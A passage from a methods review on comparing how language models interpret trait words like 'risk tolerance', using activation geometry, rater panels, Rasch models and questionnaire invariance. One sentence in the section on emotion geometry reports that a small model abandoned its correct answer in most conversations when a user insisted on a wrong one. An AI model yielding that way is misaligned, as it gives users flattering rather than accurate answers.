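With only four traits, one entry can change the correlation a lot, so a reliable comparison would need many more traits. It would also need a benchmark for what counts as a low correlation. The researcher could split Model A's replies in half, build a profile of "risk tolerance" from each half, and correlate the two. A correlation of 0.64 with Model B would point to a real difference if the two halves correlated at 0.95, but not if they correlated at 0.65.

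Even a reliable difference in geometry may not affect what the models do. Geng and colleagues didn't test whether Qwen uses the structure they found. Steering can help test this, and Scherbakov and colleagues found that adding their directions changed replies as intended for almost every pair of opposites. But a direction may change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves, so a researcher would have to check both.

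### Evidence that models converge

Existing comparisons suggest that models organise traits in similar ways. Lu and colleagues computed 240 trait directions each for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, then found each model's principal components, the axes along which its trait directions vary most. They measured how close each trait was to each axis and correlated those values between models. The correlations were all above 0.81 for the first axis, reaching 0.93 between Gemma and Qwen, and were at least 0.70 for the second and third.

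The axes still differed across models. In Gemma and Qwen, the first axis runs from calm, methodical traits to edgy, mercurial ones. In Llama, it runs from agreeable traits to antagonistic ones, and the five traits nearest the antagonistic end include "impulsive", "petty" and "bitter". Llama may associate impulsiveness with hostility more closely than the other two models do, but the evidence is weak because small changes in similarity can alter a list of five traits.

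*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared tables of similarities directly, for 21 words such as "afraid", "proud" and "calm". In five of the six families of small models studied, the tables agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between families. Post-training made little difference in these five, since each pretrained model's table correlated with that of its post-trained version at 0.92 or more. In the sixth family, the table for the pretrained Gemma-3 1B correlated with every other model's at only about 0.2. Jeong treats that figure as unreliable because nearly all of this model's activations point the same way.

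Two of the models behaved very differently even though their emotion tables were similar, with a correlation of 0.81. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up its correct answer in eight of ten conversations, compared with two of ten for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama also followed formatting instructions better. Models can therefore behave differently while relating concepts to one another in similar ways. However, neither behavioral test had much to do with emotion, so comparing the models' geometry for "stubborn" or "compliant" would be a stronger test.

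Scherbakov and colleagues compared individual concepts' similarity profiles between models, which is the closest comparison to the one that "risk tolerance" would need. The models shared much of their geometry, but of the 20 words that each concept's direction most promotes as output, two models had on average only about one in common. For "speculation", Qwen's list included "desperate" and "dream", Llama's "certain" and "depending", and Gemma's "imagination". Concepts with less overlap in words did not have profiles that differed more between models, so these lists are a poor guide to differences in meaning.

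Part of this convergence may come from the shared material, since Jeong's models all read the same passages and Scherbakov and colleagues' models all read the same stories. Similar geometry then shows that the models represent the same examples of pride or honesty in similar ways, but not that they would choose the same examples.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) avoided this limitation by asking 21 models to list properties or situations they associated with 293 abstract nouns. A model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned emotions less. The best model's pattern across the words correlated with the human pattern at 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups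 of people. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

A second experiment with different words and categories gave the same result for abstract words, but for concrete words the models were about as close to people as to one another. Trait words are abstract, so two models from different developers may well share an interpretation of "risk tolerance" that their users don't. This evidence is indirect because Chlapanis and colleagues compared written associations rather than activations. Four categories are also too coarse to catch many differences. If one model associated risk with gambling and another with negligence, both answers could fall into the same category.

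When Chlapanis and colleagues instead named a dimension, such as emotion or colour, and asked how strongly a word related to it, the correlation between the best model's ratings and people's rose to 0.76. Models can apparently recognise connections that they wouldn't produce unprompted. Giving a model a trait word along with its opposite and a scenario may therefore reveal more agreement than giving it the word alone.

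### What a high overall correlation can hide

A correlation between whole tables is weak evidence of how well two models agree on any one trait. In a table of 385 traits, "risk tolerance" would appear in about 0.5 per cent of the pairs. If two models agreed perfectly on every other pair but had unrelated rows for "risk tolerance", their tables would still correlate at about 0.995, assuming that this row varied about as much as the rest.

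In Geng and colleagues' comparison with humans, the overall correlation was 0.77, but correlations for single rows ranged from 0.92 (empath to psychopath) to −0.14 (activist to nonpartisan). Most of the rows that matched worst belonged to scales on which people rated many characters near the middle, or to scales that barely describe personality, such as Coke or Pepsi. A low correlation for one row may therefore mean that the trait is poorly defined, not that the two sides understand it differently.

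Broad axes can also inflate the correlation for a single row. When Geng and colleagues removed the strongest axis, intellectual competence, from every direction, the model's agreement with people fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Two models may both represent a trait as broadly sensible or broadly sloppy and still differ in how they relate it to its closer neighbours. The three axes that Lu and colleagues compared account for less than 70 per cent of the variation in each model, so a difference over one word could easily lie in the remainder. For "risk tolerance", the most informative comparisons are with close neighbours such as "bold", "reckless", "careless" and "curious". Adding hundreds of distant traits would mostly test whether the models represent personality in general in similar ways.

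Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found the same problem in ratings of ordinary words. Twenty people and five models rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including space, emotion and animacy (how much a word relates to living things). The newer, probably larger models came closer to people in how the dimensions related to one another. But animacy stood apart from the other dimensions in the models' ratings, while space stood out most in people's. The models' ratings of emotion and animacy also didn't agree significantly more with people's as the models got larger.

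### How prompts and filters affect the result

Geng and colleagues tried prompts that named only a trait, only a character known for it, or both. On the 220 scales for which all three kinds of prompt worked, the model's correlation with people was 0.64 with the trait alone, 0.71 with the character alone and 0.78 with both. The wording of the prompt can therefore change the correlation by 0.14 within a single model.

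The prompt also determines which traits remain in the comparison. Of 402 scales, 255 had enough clear replies when the prompt named only the trait, compared with 385 when it also named a character. Geng and colleagues checked 54 scales with one harmful end, and in 18 of them trait-only prompts produced too few usable replies for that end. Safety training makes the model less likely to act out such traits. This could be a serious problem for "risk tolerance", because related traits such as "reckless" might drop out for a model with heavier safety training and remain for another. The researcher could then compare only the traits that both models act out, and might miss the difference they were looking for.

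Two models measured in the same way can look much more alike than one model measured in two ways. Jeong built two emotion tables for each model, one from activations while the model read about emotions and one from activations while it wrote about them. The two tables correlated at only 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. Storing the model's numbers less precisely, with everything else unchanged, produced tables that correlated with the originals at 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. When eight choices about the writing method changed together, including the number of prompts and the layer, the correlation fell to about 0.03 or less in both models. Researchers therefore can't compare models by taking one model's table from one study and another model's table from a different study.

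Some choices matter less. Scherbakov and colleagues presented their stories in five formats, such as a user's message or the model's own reply, and the resulting directions had average cosine similarities of 0.92 or more. They used the same large set of stories in every format, which probably explains much of the contrast with Jeong's results.

The model judge creates a subtler problem because it can hide differences between models. Geng and colleagues dropped every reply that GPT-4.1-mini didn't place clearly at one end of the scale. Stricter cutoffs barely changed the results, but the researchers couldn't test the effect of restoring the rejected replies. Suppose Model B shows risk tolerance by skipping safety checks, but the judge associates it with gambling. The judge would reject many of B's most typical replies, and the remaining ones would make B look more like Model A. Supplying a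 description of each trait also makes models look more alike. Lu and colleagues supplied descriptions when generating their prompts, and Zeng and colleagues supplied definitions in their 53-trait comparison. A test for differences in meaning should give each model only the word and its opposite, and use a judge only to remove refusals and incoherent text. The directions would be noisier, so the researcher would need more replies from each model.

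## Asking several models to rate the same conduct

Two models can relate traits in similar ways and still describe the same person differently. The most direct way to test for this is to have each model rate the people in the same transcripts or vignettes on a trait. If the ratings differ, the researcher has to find out whether the models disagree about who shows more of the trait or only about how high a number to give.

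### Agreement in order and agreement in level

In another invented example, Models A, B and C rate the risk tolerance of four people from 0 to 100. The figures in brackets show how far each rating is from that model's average.

| Person | Type of risk | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investor puts all her savings into one start-up | Money | 80 (+30) | 70 (+30) | 60 (+15) |
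| A trader borrows money to buy shares | Money | 60 (+10) | 50 (+10) | 20 (−25) |
| A patient stops taking his heart medicine without asking a doctor | Health | 40 (−10) | 30 (−10) | 70 (+25) |
| A cyclist rides without a helmet | Health | 20 (−30) | 10 (−30) | 30 (−15) |
| Average | | 50 | 40 | 45 |

Model B gives everyone 10 points less than Model A does. Once we subtract each model's average, their ratings are identical, so A and B differ only in how they use the scale. Model C's average is closer to A's, but C puts the patient first and the trader last. The correlation between A and C is

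400 / √(2,000 × 1,700) ≈ 0.22

where 400 is the sum of the products of their paired deviations, and 2,000 and 1,700 are the sums of their squared deviations. Their rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.

Whether two models rank the conduct in the same order is therefore a separate question from whether they rate it at the same level. Comparing only the averages would make C seem closer to A than B is, and looking only at correlations would miss the difference between A and B.

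Model C gives the two people who take risks with money an average rating of 40, compared with 70 from Model A, and the two who take risks with their health an average of 50, compared with 30. Within each type, C ranks the two people in the same order as A, but the gap between its ratings is twice as large. So C seems to weigh health risks more heavily than A does and to spread its ratings more widely. With only four vignettes, one odd rating could produce much of this pattern, so a real test would need several vignettes of each type and repeated ratings.

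### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting averages can mislead on a short scale. A strict rater can't go below 1 on a five-point scale, so it may give the same rating to a mild case and a very mild one. Researchers who study exam markers therefore often model the probability of each rating instead. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied one such model, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of news summaries:

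log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

The left-hand side is the log-odds that a rater gives the next higher rating, c + 1, instead of c. On the right, θ_i is the level of item i. If the item is a vignette, this would be how much of the trait the person in it shows. ρ_r is the severity of rater r, and δ_d is the difficulty of criterion d. "Reckless" would probably have a higher difficulty than "bold", because raters need to see more before they apply it. The threshold τ_c allows some steps on the scale, such as the step from 4 to 5, to be harder than others.

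Suppose a vignette has a level of 2, and the criterion and the step from 3 to 4 each have a value of 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a rater with a severity of 2, the log-odds are −1, so a 4 is about 0.37 times as likely.

Severity lowers the log-odds by the same amount for every vignette. It can therefore describe how Model B differs from Model A, but not how Model C does, because two raters who differ only in severity should put the vignettes in the same order. To describe C, a researcher can add a term for each combination of rater and type of conduct:

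log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c + φ_rt

The new term, φ_rt, is positive if rater r gives conduct of type t higher ratings than the rest of the equation predicts. Model C would have a negative term for money and a positive one for health. If that pattern held over many vignettes, it would be good evidence that C means something different by "risk tolerance".

If one model rates a cyclist without a helmet as more risk-tolerant than other models do, that isn't conclusive evidence that it means something different by "risk tolerance", because it may think cycling without a helmet is more dangerous. The comparison also only shows how a model differs from the rest of the panel. If every model ignored risks to health, the comparison could show no difference between them.

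The basic model also makes strong assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that it treats all raters as equally consistent, and that even more flexible versions usually give each rater the same severity for everyone it rates. The basic model would need another term to account for Model C's wider spread of ratings. Ignoring such differences can make language models seem to mean different things by a trait word when they don't. If most of the money vignettes were extreme and most of the health ones mild, a language model that bunched its ratings around the middle would seem to underrate money and overrate health. The vignettes of each type should therefore cover a similar range.

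### How far panels of models agree

Large panels of models often rank the same conduct in nearly the same order. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models rate twelve fictional students on a seven-point scale for how likeable and easy to get along with they seemed. The profiles described traits such as warmth, entitlement and how the student handled conflict. Each model rated every profile three times and gave very similar ratings each time.

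The models ranked social attraction very similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models. But their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09, and the standard deviations of their ratings ranged from 1.10 to 2.41. The models appear to mean much the same thing by "social attraction" but use the rating scale differently.

The design made agreement on order easy, however. Mahmud and colleagues wrote four attractive, four mixed and four unattractive profiles. If two models sorted the profiles into these three groups and then ordered each group at random, their rank correlation would still average about 0.90. The observed correlation of 0.95 is higher, so the models also agreed to some extent within the groups, but it is weaker evidence of agreement on subtle cases than it seems.

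A high correlation can hide a disagreement about a particular character. Fourteen models and 198 people rated six shorter profiles, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98. The models rated attractive profiles about half a point higher than people did and unattractive ones about half a point lower, so their ratings were more spread out. But people preferred Theo, who shows limited warmth and is not always available, to Priya, while the models preferred Priya. The order was the same when Mahmud and colleagues swapped the characters' genders and renamed them Thea and Arjun. They suggest that the models penalised Theo's lack of warmth more heavily than people did, but they didn't vary his traits one at a time to check.

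Smaller studies of trait ratings support the same conclusion. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) had people and models score users' conversations with an AI on traits such as how often the user asked for concepts to be clarified. People and models agreed more on the order of the scores than on their level, and agreement varied considerably by trait. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini rate the same dialogues on the Big Five personality traits. Their ratings had moderate to strong correlations and small differences in level. Those figures compare averages over 20 dialogues at a time, so the two models could have disagreed more about single dialogues. Agreement also varied by trait in the 25-model study by Contreras, where people and model judges agreed least about deference.

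### What remains after correcting for strictness

Essay marking shows more clearly how much models disagree about overall strictness and how much about particular cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. But all twelve models' marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlations alone would not have revealed the 219-point difference in strictness.

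Because every model marked every essay several times, Sunkavalli could divide up the variation in marks.

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Some models are stricter overall | 16.7% |
| Some models are stricter on certain topics | 1.0% |
| Models disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
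| The same model gives the same essay different marks | 7.8% |

Models disagreed about particular essays almost as much as they differed in overall strictness. Random variation has its own row in the table, so it doesn't explain this disagreement. Very little of the disagreement depended on the essay's topic, which is the closest equivalent here to a type of conduct. We wouldn't expect what a model means by good writing to change with the topic, so the low figure is reassuring about the method. For "risk tolerance", if a large share of the disagreement depended on the type of conduct, that would indicate that the models mean different things by the term.

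Sunkavalli corrected for strictness by using 100 essays with human marks to estimate how far each model was from the human standard, then subtracting that amount from its other marks. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and correcting for spread as well reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining error comes from imperfections in the human marks, but much of it is disagreement that no adjustment of the scale would remove.

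A model's strictness also varies with its version and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Rewording the marking instructions barely changed the models' order of strictness in Portuguese, but changed it considerably for a set of English essays. Researchers therefore have to measure how a model uses the scale with the same version and prompt they use for the trait ratings.

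How harshly a model marks may also vary with the quality of the essay. Compared with human markers, the models seemed generous to the weakest Portuguese essays and harsh to the strongest. Some of this is a statistical artifact, because chance raised some of the highest human marks. When Sunkavalli corrected for this by using two independent human marks for each English essay, the models still compressed the range of marks in two of the four sets, but not in the third, and they stretched it in the fourth. A pattern like this could be mistaken for a difference in meaning if the vignettes for one type of conduct showed more of the trait than those for another.

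Hate speech ratings show disagreement about particular words. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine models 5,990 social media comments and the ten questions that people had already answered about them, such as whether a comment was insulting, dehumanised a group or called for violence. They fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers and compared it with one fitted to people's. The two fits ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Relative to the other questions, though, the models applied "hate speech" more readily than people did and "dehumanise" less readily. A single severity term can't produce both shifts, so they also fitted a separate term for each combination of model and question.

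The models also differed from people in how much their ratings depended on which group a comment targeted. Studying a trait word would require a very similar comparison, with types of conduct in place of targeted groups. But both results come from comparing models with people, and two models could differ from people in the same way, so these results don't show that models differ from one another.

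Raters can agree closely without using a scale properly. The models agreed well on the question about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they didn't use its five options as a steady progression. At least one middle option was never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. A researcher who treated the options as evenly spaced numbers would get misleading averages.

Disagreement that remains after such corrections may also come from mistakes. Cong and colleagues took ratings of 1,600 summaries on four criteria from eight people and 17 small open language models. They fitted the Rasch model separately to each group's ratings, then measured the gap between each rating and the Rasch prediction. People and language models mostly had large gaps on different cases, with a correlation of 0.15. On consistency (whether the summary's claims match the article), 75 per cent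 of the language models' cases had gaps above their median, compared with 51 per cent of people's. On coherence, the figures were 35 per cent for language models and 57 per cent for people.

Cong and colleagues' explanation is that judging consistency requires checking facts against the article, which is hard for small models. This seems more likely than people and models meaning different things by "consistent". Vignettes for a trait word should therefore be short and simple, and a researcher could first ask each model a factual question about them. Asking about one trait at a time also helps. When Sunkavalli's models marked each aspect of an essay in a separate request, the tendency for one overall impression to affect all the marks fell by about half.

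### The same facts in different categories

Raters can agree on the facts and still differ in interpretation, as a study of the Thai bar exam shows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers out of 10. All of them had the question, the official marking rules and a model answer. Under the rules, the mark depends on whether the conclusion is correct and whether the reasoning is "unusable", "acceptable", "good" and so on. A correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 mark, while one with good reasoning earns 7 or 8.

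Three of the answers reached the correct conclusion about a company's debts without citing the section of the law that decides the question. The rules don't cover how to mark this omission. On one of these answers, all three examiners accepted the conclusion and noticed the missing citation. One thought the omission made the reasoning unusable and gave 1 mark. The other two thought the candidate had made the relevant argument without naming the section, and gave 7 and 8.

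The strict examiner was much stricter than the other two only on the three disputed answers. This examiner's average on those was 1.3, which was 5.6 below the average of the other two. On the twelve other answers it was 5.5, about 0.7 below. A severity term would predict roughly the same gap for both groups of answers. The added term for rater and type of case would capture the much larger gap on the disputed answers, though that gap is based on only three answers to one question.

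Most models' marks were closer to those of the lenient examiners. On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave an average of at least 5 marks, three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with 2.3. On the answer described above, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all identified the missing section but rated the reasoning "acceptable", a category between the examiners' two readings, and gave 5.5 or 6 marks.

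Three small models show why a score needs interpreting. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8, because it rewarded the correct conclusion even when it judged the reasoning faulty. GPT-5.4 Nano gave two of them 1 mark or less for their faulty reasoning but gave the third 5.5, so it didn't apply the strict reading reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.8, but it gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its average reflects an unusual way of using the scale rather than a compromise between the two readings.

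Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tested how much the shared materials contributed to agreement among the three large models. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.77 with all the materials, 0.57 without the marking rules and 0.47 without the model answer. Mistakes about the law may explain some of the drop, but the drop also suggests that models will agree less about a bare phrase such as "risk tolerance" than about one with a definition and examples.

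Agreement among models can also hide an ambiguity. A researcher who had asked only the 22 models would have had little reason to suspect that the rules could be read another way. It would be useful to have people rate the vignettes too and to look at their individual ratings, since an average would hide a minority reading.

### The numbers behind "likely" and "possible"

Researchers can directly compare the probabilities that different models assign to the same word, such as "likely". A model that assigns it 70 per cent uses it in a weaker sense than one that assigns it 85 per cent. A risk tolerance rating of 70 has no such meaning outside the rating scale, so a gap between ratings of 70 and 85 might reflect only how each model uses the scale.

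In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate eleven probability words and phrases from 0 to 100, ten times each. On average, the models ordered them as people do. They also agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", which suggests they used the scale in the same way, so their disagreements about other words are more likely to be about meaning. A test of "risk tolerance" could include similar fixed points, such as someone who refuses every gamble and someone who accepts every one.

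"Possible" produced the most disagreement. The models' average was about 51, compared with about 37 for people in older studies. Human answers to "possible" tend to fall into two groups, one near zero and one near 50, so few people's answers are close to the human average. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85, while the models' add up to about 96, so the models seem to treat the two words as closer to exact opposites.

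Asking models to explain their answers generally made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. For the word "possible", however, several of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, each gave much more varied answers when they had to explain them. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining brought out more than one reading of the word. If so, a model may not have a single meaning for an ambiguous word, and the one number it usually gives would not show this.

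The models' explanations also showed that some answers came from simple confusion. GPT-5.4 Nano sometimes reversed the scale, and once gave "impossible" a 90 per cent chance. In several replies, gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur, instead of what "almost certain" means. Including such replies in an average could make it look as if the model gives a word an unusual meaning.

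Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used the words consistently. They gave the model a probability, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Mistral 7B's were off by 27 points, which is worse than the 25 expected from answering 50 every time. Comparing Mistral's reading of a word with another model's is of little use if Mistral doesn't use the word consistently. The same check could work for a trait word. A model would describe someone with a risk tolerance of 70, then rate that description in a new conversation.

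A model's reading of a probability word can also depend on whether the model judges the statement to be true. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ten models and 94 people sentences about what someone else believed, such as that Sonia thinks it unlikely to rain today, and asked how probable that person thought the event was. For statements that nobody could check, seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

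When the statements were trivia, the models' own knowledge affected their ratings. The six best models gave the same expressions numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, although the question was only about the speaker's belief. The difference was much smaller for people. "Possible" was again the least stable expression, with a gap of 49.5 points between true and false statements.

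A model might call a climber bold if he reaches the summit and reckless if he falls, even though the risk he took was the same. If one model's ratings depended on the outcome and another's did not, the two could seem to disagree about which kinds of conduct count as risk-tolerant. A researcher can avoid this by leaving the outcome out of the vignettes, or test for it by giving each model the same vignette with each outcome.

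## When questionnaire scores can be compared across models

When several models rate the same transcript, they all judge the same material. A questionnaire asks each model about itself, so a gap between two scores may come from a difference between the models or from the questions working differently for each of them. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare men with women or one country with another. Before they compare average scores, they check for measurement invariance. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) defines this as respondents with the same level of the trait having the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

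### From trait level to item score

Researchers usually describe the answer to a questionnaire item with a straight line:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on the item, ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, and ε is random error. The loading λ is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept α is the average score of a respondent whose trait level is zero. It works much like a rater's severity in the Rasch model, except that each item has its own intercept.

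In an invented example, Models A and B answer the item "I am comfortable taking chances" on a scale from 1 to 5. Both models have a trait level of 0.5 and a loading of 0.8 on the item. But the intercept is 3.4 for Model A and 2.6 for Model B, so A scores 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.8 on average and B scores 3.0. Over ten such items the totals would be 38 and 30, even though the models have the same risk tolerance. Model B would need a trait level of 1.5 to match A's score.

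Loadings can differ too. If the loading were 0.8 for Model A and 0.2 for Model B, one extra unit of risk tolerance would raise A's answer by 0.8 points and B's by only 0.2. The item would then be a much weaker measure of risk tolerance for B than for A, perhaps because B interprets "chances" differently.

Psychologists test for invariance in three steps, and each step permits more comparisons.

| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
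|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | Whether the questionnaire picks out the same traits |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the trait goes with other things, such as the size of bets |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Unequal loadings may mean that an item has different meanings in the two groups, as *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) explains. Unequal intercepts more naturally suggest that the groups use the response scale differently, at least if the intercepts all differ in the same direction. If only the health items have lower intercepts for Model B, "risk tolerance" may not cover health risks for that model.

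To run the test, researchers fit a statistical model to the answers from both groups, force the loadings to be equal, then force the intercepts to be equal, and check how much the fit worsens each time. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, where 1 is best and a fall of more than 0.01 counts against invariance. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate men and women filling in a questionnaire. The index was 0.954 in the initial model and 0.953 with equal loadings, but 0.932 with equal intercepts. The items therefore had similar loadings for simulated men and women, but some intercepts differed, so a gap between the two groups' average scores would be hard to interpret.

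The test cannot always distinguish a lower level of the trait from a habit of choosing lower numbers. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.8 and Model B scores 0.8 lower than Model A on all of them. B may have one unit less of the trait, or it may tend to choose lower numbers, and either could produce the same scores. Reverse-keyed items, such as "I avoid chances when I can", help separate the two. A less risk-tolerant model should score lower on the ordinary items and higher on the reversed ones, whereas a model that tends to choose low numbers will score lower on both.

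It is also unclear what should count as a group when the respondents are language models. The test needs many respondents with different trait levels, but each model is a single system. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and treated the runs as a population, but had to drop 18 items because the answers never varied. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions from the European Social Survey. No model used every answer option that people use, and four models gave no usable estimate of how the items fit together.

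### What models do with human questionnaires

Questionnaires written for humans have mostly failed these tests when models answered them. Contreras summarises a 2023 study by Florian Dorner and others, in which three models took a Big Five personality inventory. The models tended to agree both with items and with their opposites, by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also didn't sort into the five traits the inventory is meant to measure. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely the items on a scale correlate, was sometimes acceptable despite these problems, so a researcher who checked only alpha could have missed them.

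Sühr and colleagues found that the item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" did not measure open-mindedness as well in GPT-4 as in people. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, and its loadings on the other four traits were at most 0.22. In repeated runs of GPT-4, it loaded about equally on open-mindedness (0.25) and neuroticism (0.24). Open-mindedness therefore accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6 per cent in GPT-4's. The comparison is slightly biased against GPT-4, because repeated runs vary mostly by chance, while the 470 people differ in how open-minded they are.

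Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, avoided this problem by giving each model information about many individual people, such as their earlier survey answers, and asking it to complete a Big Five questionnaire as each person would. Gemma-4-31B grouped the items into the expected five traits however much information it received, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so under only one of the conditions. The models' groupings became more alike when they had more information. But no model's loadings matched people's under any condition, and more than half of the items had loadings that differed significantly from people's. Because the models were answering as other people, these results concern how they connect the items to one another, not how they describe themselves.

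The study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues offers an explanation for much of this. Its equation splits each answer into a trait and a response bias towards one end of the scale:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

The midpoint of the scale is m, θ is the trait level on the same scale, and b is the response bias. The average answer should be θ + b for ordinary items and 2m − θ + b for reversed items. Subtracting the reversed average from the ordinary average, halving the result and adding m gives the trait level. Half the sum of the two averages, minus m, gives the bias.

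The table applies this to two invented models on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.0 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

On the ordinary items alone, Model A looks much more risk-tolerant than Model B. When both kinds of item are included, the two models have the same estimated risk tolerance, and the gap in their scores on the ordinary items comes entirely from bias.

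The same reasoning applies to a panel of models. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on ordinary items should score low on reversed ones, so the two averages will be negatively correlated. If respondents differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Among 20,993 people who took a 300-item Big Five inventory, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the 56 models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues convert a correlation ρ into the share of variation due to bias with the formula (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, this gives (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84 per cent for models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9 per cent for people. Across all five traits, it gives the range of 81 to 90 per cent for models mentioned earlier.

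Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but the correlations stayed positive without them, at +0.55 to +0.74. Removing reversed items that contain a negation, which models often misread, also left the correlations almost unchanged.

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 measures of risk preference from the battery that Frey and colleagues had used with people. The response bias was about 1.7 times as large on these measures as on the personality inventory. On measures with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On measures with equal numbers of reversed and non-reversed items, the answers were barely correlated. Across the personality and risk measures, the higher the proportion of reversed items, the less consistent the models looked (a correlation of −0.95, compared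 with −0.41 for people).

A preference for certain answer labels can distort choice tests just as it can distort questionnaires. If the gamble is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear risk-tolerant. Two models could then make identical choices across a set of lotteries because they favour the same label, so researchers who want to match models by behaviour should vary which option is the gamble.

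The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the share of any one answer. It would be high if the models had similar personalities, and their estimated traits did cluster near the midpoint. Most of the panel were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias on average, though still more than the average person.

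The other 10 to 19 per cent is not a clean measure of the trait either. A model that has learned to sound agreeable will agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I am cruel", as a kind model would, so this method counts self-presentation as part of the trait. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measures self-presentation separately. It gives a model the same inventory twice, with instructions first to answer honestly and then to make a good impression, and calculates how far the scores move. A small shift is hard to interpret, though, because a model that already gives the approved answers under the honest instructions has little room to shift.

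Nobody knows what causes the response bias. Meyer and colleagues doubt that it comes from training models to be agreeable, because some models lean towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end. Some models may confuse the two ends. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), labelling the ends in words, instead of giving only a range of numbers, changed models' answers to reversed items. The answers changed in the way we would expect if the models had been misreading the direction of the scale. Labelling both ends is therefore an easy precaution for anyone who asks a model to rate itself from 0 to 100.

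### An investor questionnaire and three models

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire that the brokerage Charles Schwab offers its customers. It has two questions about how long the customer will invest for and five about risk tolerance. The prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor". Each model answered the whole questionnaire 100 times, in a new conversation each time.

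GPT-4o had an average risk score of 24.68, Gemini 20.00 and Llama 19.68. Combined with the models' answers about time, these scores classed GPT-4o as a "moderately aggressive" investor and the other two as "moderate". GPT-4o and Llama gave significantly different answers to all five risk questions. The differences are therefore not random variation between runs, but they could still come from unequal intercepts, meaning that models with the same risk tolerance would score differently.

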